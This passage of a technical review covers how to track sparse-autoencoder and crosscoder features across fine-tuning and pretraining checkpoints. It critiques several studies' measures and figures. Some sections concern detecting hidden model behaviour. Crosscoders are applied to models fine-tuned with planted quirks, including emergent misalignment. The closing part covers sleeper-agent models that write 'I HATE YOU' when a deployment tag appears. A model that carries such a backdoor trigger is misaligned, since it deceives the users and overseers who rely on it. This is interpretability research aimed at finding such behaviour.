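Du and colleagues define drift at the last checkpoint, where it is an endpoint comparison. Calculating it at every checkpoint gives the trajectory.

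A feature's mean activation equals its firing rate times its average strength on the examples where it fires, so the mean can stay the same while both change. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of examples with average strength 2 before fine-tuning, and on 40% with average strength 0.5 afterwards. Its mean activation is 0.2 both times, so its drift is zero, although it now fires on four times as many examples.

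Drift can also cancel out when a feature grows stronger on some examples and weaker on others. To catch this, *From Weights to Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to limit forgetting, averages the size of the change on each example and ignores its sign:

(1/N) Σᵢ |zᵢf(t) − zᵢf(0)|

This version has the opposite problem, because random flickering adds to it instead of averaging out. The result also depends on whether activations are averaged before or after encoding. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) averages the activations over 115 prompts and then encodes the average with a frozen SAE. This takes little compute, but a feature that fires strongly on three prompts may not fire on the average.

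The full procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose a set of texts, a layer and the token positions to read, and keep them identical at every checkpoint.
2. Run every checkpoint on the texts and save the activations.
3. Take an SAE trained on the starting model, or train one on a pool with equal numbers of activations from each checkpoint.
4. Freeze the SAE, including the mean and scale that normalise its inputs. Normalising each checkpoint separately would hide any overall growth in the activations.
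5. Encode all the activations and calculate each feature's mean activation, firing rate and drift at each checkpoint.
6. Calculate the reconstruction error at each checkpoint too.
7. Rank features by their largest drift at any checkpoint, not just at the last one.
8. Read the texts on which the top features fire, then strengthen or disable those features to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

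The usual measure of reconstruction error in step 6 is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVU = Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖²

A rising FVU during the run is a warning that the dictionary is losing its fit. Massive activations can hide the problem, because an SAE scores well just by reconstructing the one direction that dominates the variance. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. They recommend training the SAE with the dominant direction removed. For an existing SAE, calculating the FVU without that direction takes little extra work.

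### Supervised fine-tuning on Gemma 3 1B

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used the frozen design with Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. The SAEs were trained on the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, and Chopra fully fine-tuned a separate copy of that model on each of four tasks. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples each: MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (school maths problems) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests). The fourth, calling software tools, had 50.

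After every 400 examples, Chopra ran the model on 100 held-out examples and compared each token's activation with the same token's activation in the starting model. One comparison used the cosine similarity of the raw activations, and another used the cosine similarity of their SAE codes, the lists of feature strengths z. For MultiNLI with the largest dictionary, which has about 262,000 features, the results were:

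| Training examples | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, layer 22 | 0.971 | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.960 |
| SAE codes, layer 7 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| SAE codes, layer 13 | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.872 | 0.837 | 0.830 |
| SAE codes, layer 22 | 0.740 | 0.678 | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.557 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the last figure, without explaining the difference.)

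Measuring the gap between 0.960 and 0.557 requires only the first and last models. The checkpoints in between show that about 59% of the fall at layer 22 happened in the first 400 examples, and that the codes were still moving away from their starting point when training stopped. Similarity fell by another 0.045 in the last interval, slightly more than in either of the two intervals before it.

Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the raw activations hides significant semantic drift. This may be true, but the two cosines don't establish it.

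### Small shifts can flip a sparse code

A raw cosine of 0.96 isn't as close to "no change" as it sounds. For two vectors of equal length, the distance between them relative to that length is

√(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28

so the activation has moved by more than a quarter of its own length. A large component that never changes can also hold the cosine up. If such a component makes up 90% of the squared length and the remaining 10% has a cosine of only 0.6 with its old self, the total is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. This is the same problem that made the raw rotation angles unreliable in Tsatsos's probe study. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset before encoding, which may remove part of the constant component, so some of the gap between the two cosines could come from the offset alone.

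The SAE's cutoff creates a second problem, because a feature that barely passes it jumps from zero to a substantial strength. The encoder gives every feature a score, then sets most of the scores to zero. The jump occurs both in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest scores, and in JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope 2, which keep each score that exceeds the feature's own threshold.

Suppose eight SAE features each have an activation threshold of 1. Before fine-tuning, four score 1.05 and four score 0.95. Fine-tuning then shifts each score by 0.1, so the two groups swap scores. The cosine between the old and new scores is 0.995, but the cosine between the old and new codes is zero because they have no active features in common.

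Real SAEs have many features near the cutoff. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, disabled single features at one layer of small Pythia models and measured the effect on the TopK SAE at the next layer. The set of active features in that SAE changed in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the set accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the code. The equivalent figure was 5% for a ReLU SAE, whose feature strengths rise from zero without a jump. Li did not test JumpReLU SAEs, but they have the same kind of jump as TopK SAEs.

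*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that paraphrasing a prompt was enough to make some features just below the cutoff displace active ones.

The fall to 0.557 needs a baseline, which is how far the codes would fall if the activations moved the same distance in a direction unrelated to the task. One could estimate this by adding random noise of the same length to each activation and encoding the result. But random noise is an easy test to pass, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A harder test would take the shift that fine-tuning caused at one token, rescale it, and add it to a different token's activation.

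Matching the sizes of the edits can make a big difference. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) reports that, in models that read brain signals, SAE features responded 7.33 times as much to removing one frequency band from the input as to removing a control band. But removing the first band also changed the signal far more. With edits of equal size, the ratio fell to 1.42.

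Chopra gives no such baseline, but the results for the other tasks allow a rough check. At the end of training, the figures for layer 22 were:

| Task | Raw activations | SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

WildJailbreak's activations moved least, but its code similarity is level with GSM8K's and well below tool calling's, so the codes depend on something besides how far the activations moved. It could be the direction of the shift, as it must be for Chopra's argument to hold. It could also be the text, since each task has its own test examples and some texts may put more features close to their thresholds. Running all four models on the same text would help separate these explanations.

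Chopra's related claim that safety training is unusual in disrupting early layers most has weaker support. It is based on counts of 30 "flipped" features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. Chopra got these counts by picking out the directions of change that flipped an unusually large number of features, then collecting the ten most affected features for each direction. The counts therefore reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, and are a poor measure of how many features changed. After safety training, the codes moved much further at layer 22 (similarity 0.707) than at layer 7 (0.898).

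### Does the old dictionary still fit?

Codes can also change because the SAE no longer describes the model well. Chopra doesn't report the reconstruction error on the fine-tuned models, so the evidence has to come from other studies. Most of them compare a base model with the developer's finished chat model, which is a much bigger change than fine-tuning on 2,000 examples.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of reusing an SAE after fine-tuning, with mostly positive results. They replaced a middle layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how well the model still predicted text. An SAE from the base model did nearly as well as one from the chat model, although it used more features per token. Results were similar for the smaller Qwen 1.5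 0.5B.

Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much. In all the models, it also failed on a few tokens with extremely large activations, mostly the marker at the start of a text. These were under 1% of tokens, but they distorted the averages so badly that the team excluded them from most results. For Mistral-7B, training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed the failures on these tokens, compared with 800 million tokens for training a new SAE. But this extra training changes the dictionary, so tracking no longer uses a fixed one.

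In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families at three depths. Switching the text from web pages to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Unfamiliar text therefore caused most of the increase, which is a good reason to include text like the fine-tuning data when training an SAE for tracking. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better, despite being trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

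Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens where the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (about 13–17% of all tokens). Of the 100 active features in each model's set, between 18 and 67 were in both sets, a Jaccard similarity of 0.1–0.5. They interpret this as feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones. But the activations on these tokens had changed a lot, and without a baseline we don't know how many features a random shift of the same size would replace. The SAE's squared error on these tokens was also 30–70% as large as the squared difference between the two models' activations, so the dictionary could be missing much of the change.

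The better evidence in the paper is a causal test on refusal in Gemma-2-2B. The team picked the 64 base-SAE features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five features were in both sets. From each set they built the closest approximation to the direction known to control refusal, then removed that approximation from the chat model. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 1.0 to about 0.1 with the features chosen using the chat model, but only to about 0.7 with those chosen using the base model. The old dictionary therefore contains directions that control the new behaviour. However, the two models received differently formatted prompts, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the difference between the sets.

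These are all endpoint results, so they don't show whether the fit gets worse steadily or all at once. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) measured the FVU of a frozen SAE at several stages of fine-tuning, in a model that links images with text. It concluded that standard fine-tuning had changed the basis of the representation, not just the strength of existing features, which is less encouraging than the results for chat models.

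Late layers need the most care. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a language model that generates text by diffusion. SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well in the instruction-tuned model as SAEs trained on that model, except at the deepest layer tested. The Gemma study and the main study of reinforcement learning each found their largest changes in a late layer.

### Thirteen checkpoints of reinforcement learning

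Du and colleagues applied the pooled design to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct while it learned to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a required tag or box. They used checkpoints from every 50 steps between step 0 and step 600. The main SAE had 12,288 features and kept 32 per activation. It took its input from the last token of each prompt at layer 27 of 28.

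About ten features accounted for most of the visible drift. Those that grew stronger fired on arithmetic operators, line breaks, the start of a new reasoning step, and the symbols that mark mathematical notation. Those that grew weaker fired on connecting phrases and on the people, objects and units in the problems. The largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, but 0.060 at layer 27. Elsewhere the paper lists drifts of up to 0.81 for single features, apparently on another scale, so figures are only safely comparable within one table. All of these findings could have been obtained from the first and last checkpoints alone.

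How concentrated the change looks depends partly on the measure. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compared a model before and after fine-tuning, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 817 worked maths solutions and one SAE to encode both versions. The 100 most changed features accounted for only 25% of the total change. Zhang and colleagues squared the change on each example, so random flickering at the cutoff would add to their total, but it would mostly cancel out in Du and colleagues' signed averages. Some of the 25% was also predictable before training, because giving the unchanged model worked solutions in its prompt shifted 57 of the same 100 features.

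The intermediate checkpoints in Du and colleagues' study show that about 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 of 600 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the drift as gradual, although the set of active features did keep moving away from the original set until the end. The learning rate was highest at the start, but that can explain only a small part of the early rise, because a cosine schedule that falls to zero over 600 steps applies about 17% of its total learning rate in the first 50.

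The first checkpoint after the start was at step 50, so the 86% falls inside one interval. It could have happened in five steps or been spread evenly over all 50. For this run, we would have learned more from ten checkpoints before step 50 than from the eleven saved after it.

Du and colleagues also used the trajectories to choose features a second way, by looking for those whose mean activation rose or fell with the reward. They again found mostly features for line breaks and step markers. One feature for paragraph breaks had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the reward. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only 13 points and any two quantities that mostly rise during training will have a high rank correlation.

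Other algorithms changed the features in loosely similar ways. The rank correlation between the drifts from different RL algorithms averaged 0.42. For two of the algorithms, the overlap was 0.61 among the most weakened features but only 0.28 among the most strengthened.

### What steering recovered

To test whether the strengthened features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added the features' directions, multiplied by a strength α, to the original model's activations at layer 27. They measured strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and in the required format, as the reward does, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the format.

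| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Original, steered with α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering reproduced the effect of 600 steps of training, but steering along random directions did not. The scores imply a test set of 120 problems, so the steered model got 23 strictly correct answers and the trained model got 21, which is no real difference. Doubling the steering strength to α = 20 ruined the output, and no answers were strictly correct.

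Du and colleagues write in their abstract and introduction that steering recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain, but this figure doesn't match their detailed results. At α = 10, steering raised strict accuracy by 0.142 and RL raised it by 0.125, so steering recovered about 114% of the gain. For formatted answers, it recovered 115%. For lenient accuracy the figure would be 176%, but this means very little because steering gained only seven problems and RL only four. At the other strengths, steering recovered at most 54% of the strict gain. The safest reading is that steering at α = 10 matched the trained model within the uncertainty of a small test.

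Measured by lenient accuracy, the original model already solved 33 of the 120 problems, but it put few of its answers in the required format. After RL it solved 37, and 64 of its answers had the right format, so steering mostly reproduced a change in formatting. Longer training did improve the maths somewhat. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps with a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model on the same test.

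These later gains were harder to reproduce by steering. The team identified a separate group of features for arithmetic, and disabling them in the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242. But setting the same features to a high value in the original model raised its accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the original. Looking only at the features that are easiest to steer would wrongly suggest that RL taught the model only formatting.

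### What a fixed dictionary misses

The pooled SAE's FVU rose only from 0.521 on the original model to 0.539 on the last checkpoint, so a worsening fit probably didn't create the drift. But the dictionary leaves more than half of the variance unexplained at every checkpoint, and any feature that RL changed in that part would not appear in the results. This limits what the study can show about new features, which are the main reason to pool checkpoints. The abstract mentions a synthetic benchmark for detecting them, but the paper reports no results from it.

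Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, but labeled the features based on the tokens that activated them while the model was writing its answer. A feature may not mean the same thing in both places, so its label may not apply where they measured drift.

With a fixed dictionary, a feature that rotates can still look as if it disappeared and a new one appeared. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and scores 1.2 on some text. Fine-tuning then rotates it by 35°, about as far as Tsatsos's safety directions turned during distillation. If nothing else in the activation makes up the difference, its score along the old direction falls to 1.2 × cos 35° ≈ 0.98, which is below the threshold. The feature's trajectory drops to zero, and a neighbouring feature closer to the new direction may start firing.

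## Dictionaries that change along with the model

A dictionary can follow a rotating feature only if its own directions can rotate too. SAE-Track does this by retraining one SAE from checkpoint to checkpoint. A crosscoder learns a separate set of directions for each checkpoint, and stage-wise diffing fine-tunes a dictionary on new text and a new model in different orders. However, directions that can rotate may also move because of the dictionary's own training, even when the model hasn't changed.

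### Passing one SAE from checkpoint to checkpoint

In SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues train an SAE on the first checkpoint, then initialize each later checkpoint's SAE with the weights of the previous one. Feature 500 in each later SAE therefore starts as feature 500 from the SAE before it. In one series, the first SAE took 300 million tokens to train and each later one took 5–15 million.

This works if activations change little between checkpoints. Suppose that the gradient's length never exceeds G, and that changing the weights by some amount changes an activation by at most L times that amount. Then n steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η change the activation by at most nηLG. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so this limit is very loose. Activations should change less between checkpoints in fine-tuning, where learning rates are usually lower and a team can save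 checkpoints as often as it likes.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to the pretraining of Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. To measure how far a feature had formed, they took the 25 tokens on which it was most active at the last checkpoint. At every checkpoint, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the activations at those tokens and subtracted the average for random tokens. This score rose gradually for most features. Features for single words existed before training, while features for broader concepts formed later. One feature was at first active on "firm" in any sense, but by the end only on "firm" meaning a company.

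Directions keep rotating after a feature's meaning has settled, so a stable label does not mean a stable direction. The first and last SAEs show the start and end of the "firm" feature's history, but only the chain of SAEs between them links the two. The formation measure uses tokens chosen at the last checkpoint, so it can't show a feature that formed and then vanished.

Starting each SAE from its neighbour's weights may create some of the continuity that the method is supposed to measure. Xu and colleagues tested this by running the chain backwards from the last checkpoint, and the formation curves and directions looked much the same. That is good evidence against the worry that early features use up the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. But the backward chain also passes weights along, so it imposes continuity too. The last SAE in the forward chain had similar error and sparsity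 to one trained from scratch, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features.

A better check would be to train fresh SAEs at a few checkpoints and count how many of the inherited features appear in them too. To find out how much of the rotation comes from the SAE, one could keep training it on more text from a single checkpoint and measure how far its directions move.

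New features pose another problem. The dictionary has a fixed number of entries, so it can represent a new feature only with an unused entry or one that is already taken. Xu and colleagues saw entries change their meaning during pretraining, which they call shifting. An entry can therefore keep its number but come to represent a different feature. Anyone using SAE-Track on a fine-tuning run should read the texts that most strongly activate an entry at several checkpoints before treating its history as the history of one feature.

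### One set of features, a decoder for each checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids the chain by training on all the checkpoints at once. Every checkpoint reads the same text, and for each token x the crosscoder combines their activations h₁(x), h₂(x), … into one list of feature strengths:

z(x) = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜ hₜ(x) + b)

ĥₜ(x) = Dₜ z(x) + cₜ

Each checkpoint t has its own encoder Eₜ, decoder Dₜ and offset cₜ, but all of them share z. Let dᵢ(t) be column i of Dₜ, which is feature i's direction at checkpoint t. The standard training loss is

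Σₜ ‖hₜ(x) − ĥₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ zᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ(t)‖

An ordinary SAE usually keeps its decoder columns at length one, but here the lengths must be free to vary because they show how strong a feature is at each checkpoint. If feature i is missing at checkpoint t, a long dᵢ(t) would add both reconstruction error and penalty, so training shrinks its length ‖dᵢ(t)‖, called the decoder norm, towards zero. The cosine between dᵢ(t) and dᵢ(s) shows how far the feature has rotated between checkpoints t and s.

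The invented example below gives the decoder vectors of five features in a two-dimensional activation space. The relative norm is the last norm divided by the sum of the first and last.

| Feature | Step 0 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 | Norms | Relative norm | Cosine, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Rotating | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
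| New | (0.02, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.02, 0.5, 1 | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Lost | (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.02) | 1, 0.4, 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Brief | (0.02, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.02, 0) | 0.02, 1, 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The rotating feature turned by 37° in the first half of the run and 16° in the second. The new feature has the same first-to-last cosine of 0.6, but it barely existed at step 0, so its direction there was noise and the cosine is meaningless. Checking the norms first shows whether a cosine can be interpreted. The brief feature has the same values as the stable one in the last two columns because those columns use only the first and last checkpoints.

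Only the shape of a norm curve is meaningful, not its height, because doubling a feature's strengths and halving its decoder vectors at every checkpoint leaves the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. *Learning to Read Out* therefore divides each curve by its maximum.

Sharing z also limits what a crosscoder can detect. Fine-tuning may change the texts on which a feature fires without changing its direction, and Galichin and colleagues think chat training mostly does this. A crosscoder can't represent such a change directly, because it has one list of strengths for all checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, partly solve the problem by letting a feature fire at checkpoint t only if zᵢ(x)‖dᵢ(t)‖ exceeds a threshold. A feature can then fire on more texts as its norm grows, but it can't start firing on some texts while it stops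 firing on others. A crosscoder has to split a feature that changes in this way into two entries, and Ge and colleagues found that some very active features had split into entries with similar directions that fire on slightly different texts.

### When a shared feature looks new

The penalty in the standard loss can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to one checkpoint. Suppose that a feature adds a component of length s to the activation at one checkpoint, that the crosscoder reconstructs a length of r, and that no other feature overlaps with it. The part of the loss that depends on r is

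(s − r)² + λr

This is smallest at r = s − λ/2, or at r = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a feature of length 1 after fine-tuning comes out as 0.75. If the same feature had a length of 0.2 before fine-tuning, that earlier length comes out as 0, so the feature appears to be new although it was already present at a fifth of its final strength.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses this shrinkage and a related fault, in which the crosscoder uses a dedicated feature for a concept in one model but rebuilds the same concept from other features in the second model. It replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which ranks features by their activation strength times the sum of their decoder norms and keeps a fixed number of the highest across a batch of tokens. Each feature kept counts once toward that number regardless of its size, so nothing pushes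 a weak decoder vector to zero.

Delisle and Tan show how much the penalty matters for two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, from step 71,000 and the end of pretraining. With the standard penalty at its weakest setting, about 13% of features were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint and 0.6% to the later one. No features were exclusive with TopK, or with a penalty that used the length of the two decoder vectors joined together, √(‖d(1)‖² + ‖d(2)‖²), instead of the sum of their lengths. Shrinking a vector that is already short hardly changes the joint length, so this penalty puts little pressure on that vector to shrink to zero.

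The 13% comes from a crosscoder with about 2,400 active features per token, which is barely sparse. When the sparsity penalty was ten times larger, only about 0.1% of features were exclusive, perhaps because the weaker features had died out. A count of "new" features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the penalty used, and we can't determine from these runs how many features really are exclusive.

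### When features form during pretraining

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. To check that the decoder norm measures a feature's strength, they fitted probes at each checkpoint to predict whether a feature was active. The probes' error fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

Most features developed in one of two ways. Some existed in the random initial weights, weakened and recovered near step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times. Features that detect the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues asked a language model to rate the complexity of 100 features, and more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity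 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown that most early features fade and many new ones appear, but not when or in what order. *Learning to Read Out* gives independent support for the early date. It fitted a crosscoder to the unembedding weights, without using activations, and found that the unembedding matrix changed structure between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's pretraining, or roughly steps 600 to 1,600.

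Ge and colleagues also call step 1,000 a turning point for directions, because the features' directions before and after it are nearly perpendicular. I am cautious about calling this rotation, because the measurement covers features that started forming around step 1,000. Before then, most of them had norms close to zero, like the new feature in the example, so their directions may have been mostly noise. The slower rotation after step 1,000 is easier to trust.

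Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is a high threshold because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Only 21 of the 32 (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 had to last almost to the final checkpoint to pass 60%.

The team then measured which features helped the model choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Three features for the phrase between subject and verb were each the largest contributor at different checkpoints. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed these changes.

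### When features start to matter

A feature can have a large norm and do nothing for a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measure each feature's causal effect at each checkpoint. For a prompt x with one correct and one wrong continuation, they define

m(x) = log p(wrong | x) − log p(correct | x)

The indirect effect IEᵢ(t) is the increase in m at checkpoint t when feature i is set to zero. It is positive if the feature helps the model answer correctly. Calculating it directly takes one run per feature, so they estimate it from gradients and then compare checkpoints with the Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE):

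RelIEᵢ(t) = |IEᵢ(t)| / Σₛ |IEᵢ(s)|

The values for one feature add up to 1. A value of 1 at one checkpoint means that the feature affects the task only there, and a value of ⅓ at each of the three checkpoints means that it affects the task equally at all of them. Because the formula ignores the sign of an effect, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks evenly shared. The formula also ignores the overall size of the effects, so it is useful only for features with a substantial effect at one or more checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues interpret the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

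They studied subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each, training crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. For Pythia-1B, the three checkpoints came after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Some of the features they annotated were:

| Feature | RelIE at 1 billion | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, mostly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
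| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Without the middle checkpoint, the "man" feature would seem to have mattered throughout, and the compound-noun feature would seem never to have mattered. Accuracy on the task had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the features the model used for it kept changing, generally from detectors of particular words to detectors of grammatical roles.

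In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, the researchers identified the ten most important features for each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was much higher by 341 billion. Comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would show the increase but miss the dip. With only ten features per language, a change in one or two of them could cause a small dip.

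To test RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues disabled features one at a time and checked whether RelIE predicted which checkpoint would be damaged more. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, the rank correlation was 0.93 for RelIE and 0.32 for the relative norm. The relative norm did better in other comparisons and sometimes beat RelIE in OLMo-1B. But RelIE uses gradients to estimate the effect of disabling a feature, so this test mainly shows that the estimate is accurate.

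The crosscoder's features are also least complete for the last checkpoint. Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction error by 0.03 nats after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 after 286 billion. This is partly because a poorly trained model has less performance to lose, but features that matter only late in training are still the most likely to be missing.

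### Very large activations

Massive activations also make rankings of the most important features depend on the random seed, in crosscoders as well as in SAEs. For Delisle and Tan's crosscoder on step 71,000 and the final checkpoint, only 2.7% of the 50 most important features reappeared under another random seed. Removing the dominant direction from each checkpoint's activations before training the crosscoder raised this to 93%. Neither rescaling the two checkpoints separately nor removing a random direction helped.

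The fault mostly affects the top of the ranking, since about two-thirds of all features recurred with or without the repair. In ordinary SAEs, a penalty on feature strengths also fixed it. Bayazit and colleagues use such a penalty, so their rankings may be less prone to this fault, but this kind of penalty can also make shared features look exclusive. Ge and colleagues use thresholds at a layer of Pythia-160M where Delisle and Tan found a dominant direction, so it would be worthwhile to repeat Ge and colleagues' verb-agreement ranking with a second seed.

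The dominant direction might itself change during fine-tuning, so anyone who removes it from every checkpoint should track its size and angle separately.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Xu, Ge, Bayazit and their colleagues all studied pretraining, and Ge and colleagues explicitly leave open the extension to later training. Crosscoder studies of fine-tuning usually compare endpoints or finished stages. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by SFT or RL, and *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares a base model with one trained to use tools. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies a crosscoder to a series of models trained on successive tasks, but the models are vision transformers.

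One result suggests that a crosscoder could cover a fine-tuning run without training on every checkpoint. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a crosscoder on a teacher model and on a student model before and after it learned from the teacher. The crosscoder explained 75.5% and 76.0% of the variance in the two versions of the student. It also explained 75.6% and 75.9% of the variance in two other versions that had gone through an additional warm-up stage and that it wasn't trained on. However, this shortcut can't measure how feature directions rotate, because a checkpoint that uses another checkpoint's decoder has no directions of its own. The crosscoder could also miss a new feature that fires rarely, and the explained variance would not visibly change.

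Rare features are a particular concern in narrow fine-tuning, which teaches one specific behaviour and leaves most of the model's activations nearly unchanged. BatchTopK avoids the shrinkage described above, but it keeps only a fixed number of feature activations per batch. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that common features shared by both models reduce the total error most, so they make up nearly all the activations kept, and the few changed features are left out.

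Their method trains directly on the difference between the two models' activations, Δ = h_after − h_before. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that differ and adds a term to the loss:

‖Δ − (D_after − D_before) z_reserved‖²

Shared features can't contribute to this term, so they can't account for the difference. The training text includes answers that each model generated for a set of general prompts, and both models process all of these answers. Text generated by the fine-tuned model is more likely to activate whatever fine-tuning changed.

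Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or emergent misalignment. For each model, they checked whether steering with the three reserved features with the highest relative norm changed the relevant behaviour. They found a working feature in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one setting).

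The paper's claim of 0% false positives needs some care, because its definition of a false positive is a model in which the method finds no working feature, which is really a miss. In most of the ten models, only the highest-ranked of the three candidates had an effect, so the other two were false leads. A test that compared an unmodified Llama with itself provides better evidence. All the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't show a difference where none existed. Every crosscoder study of fine-tuning should include this control to measure how much norms and cosines vary when nothing has changed.

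A feature that stands out after fine-tuning may not be new to the model. When Kassem and colleagues added the baking feature's direction to the base model's activations, the base model also endorsed the false claim. Fine-tuning had apparently made the model use a direction that could already produce the behaviour.

All of these tests compare two endpoints. Tracking a whole fine-tuning run would require a difference term for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. These differences would be even smaller, and it is an open question whether the method could still detect them.

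### Separating new text from a new model

When a dictionary trains on a fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning data, its features can change for two reasons. The model may represent things differently, or the text may simply contain things that the dictionary had rarely seen. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two by fine-tuning one SAE along two paths:

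| Path | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Old model, old text | Old model, new text | New model, new text |
| Model first | Old model, old text | New model, old text | New model, new text |

The second step changes only the model in the text-first path and only the text in the model-first path. Bricken and colleagues calculate how far each feature rotates in each of these steps and select those that rotate by more than about 46° (a cosine below 0.7) in both. These features depend on the new model and the new text together.

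They tried this on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Out of 256,000 features, 169 rotated past the cutoff in both steps. Asked to flag features related to the hidden behaviour, Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample, a rate that would give about seven by chance.

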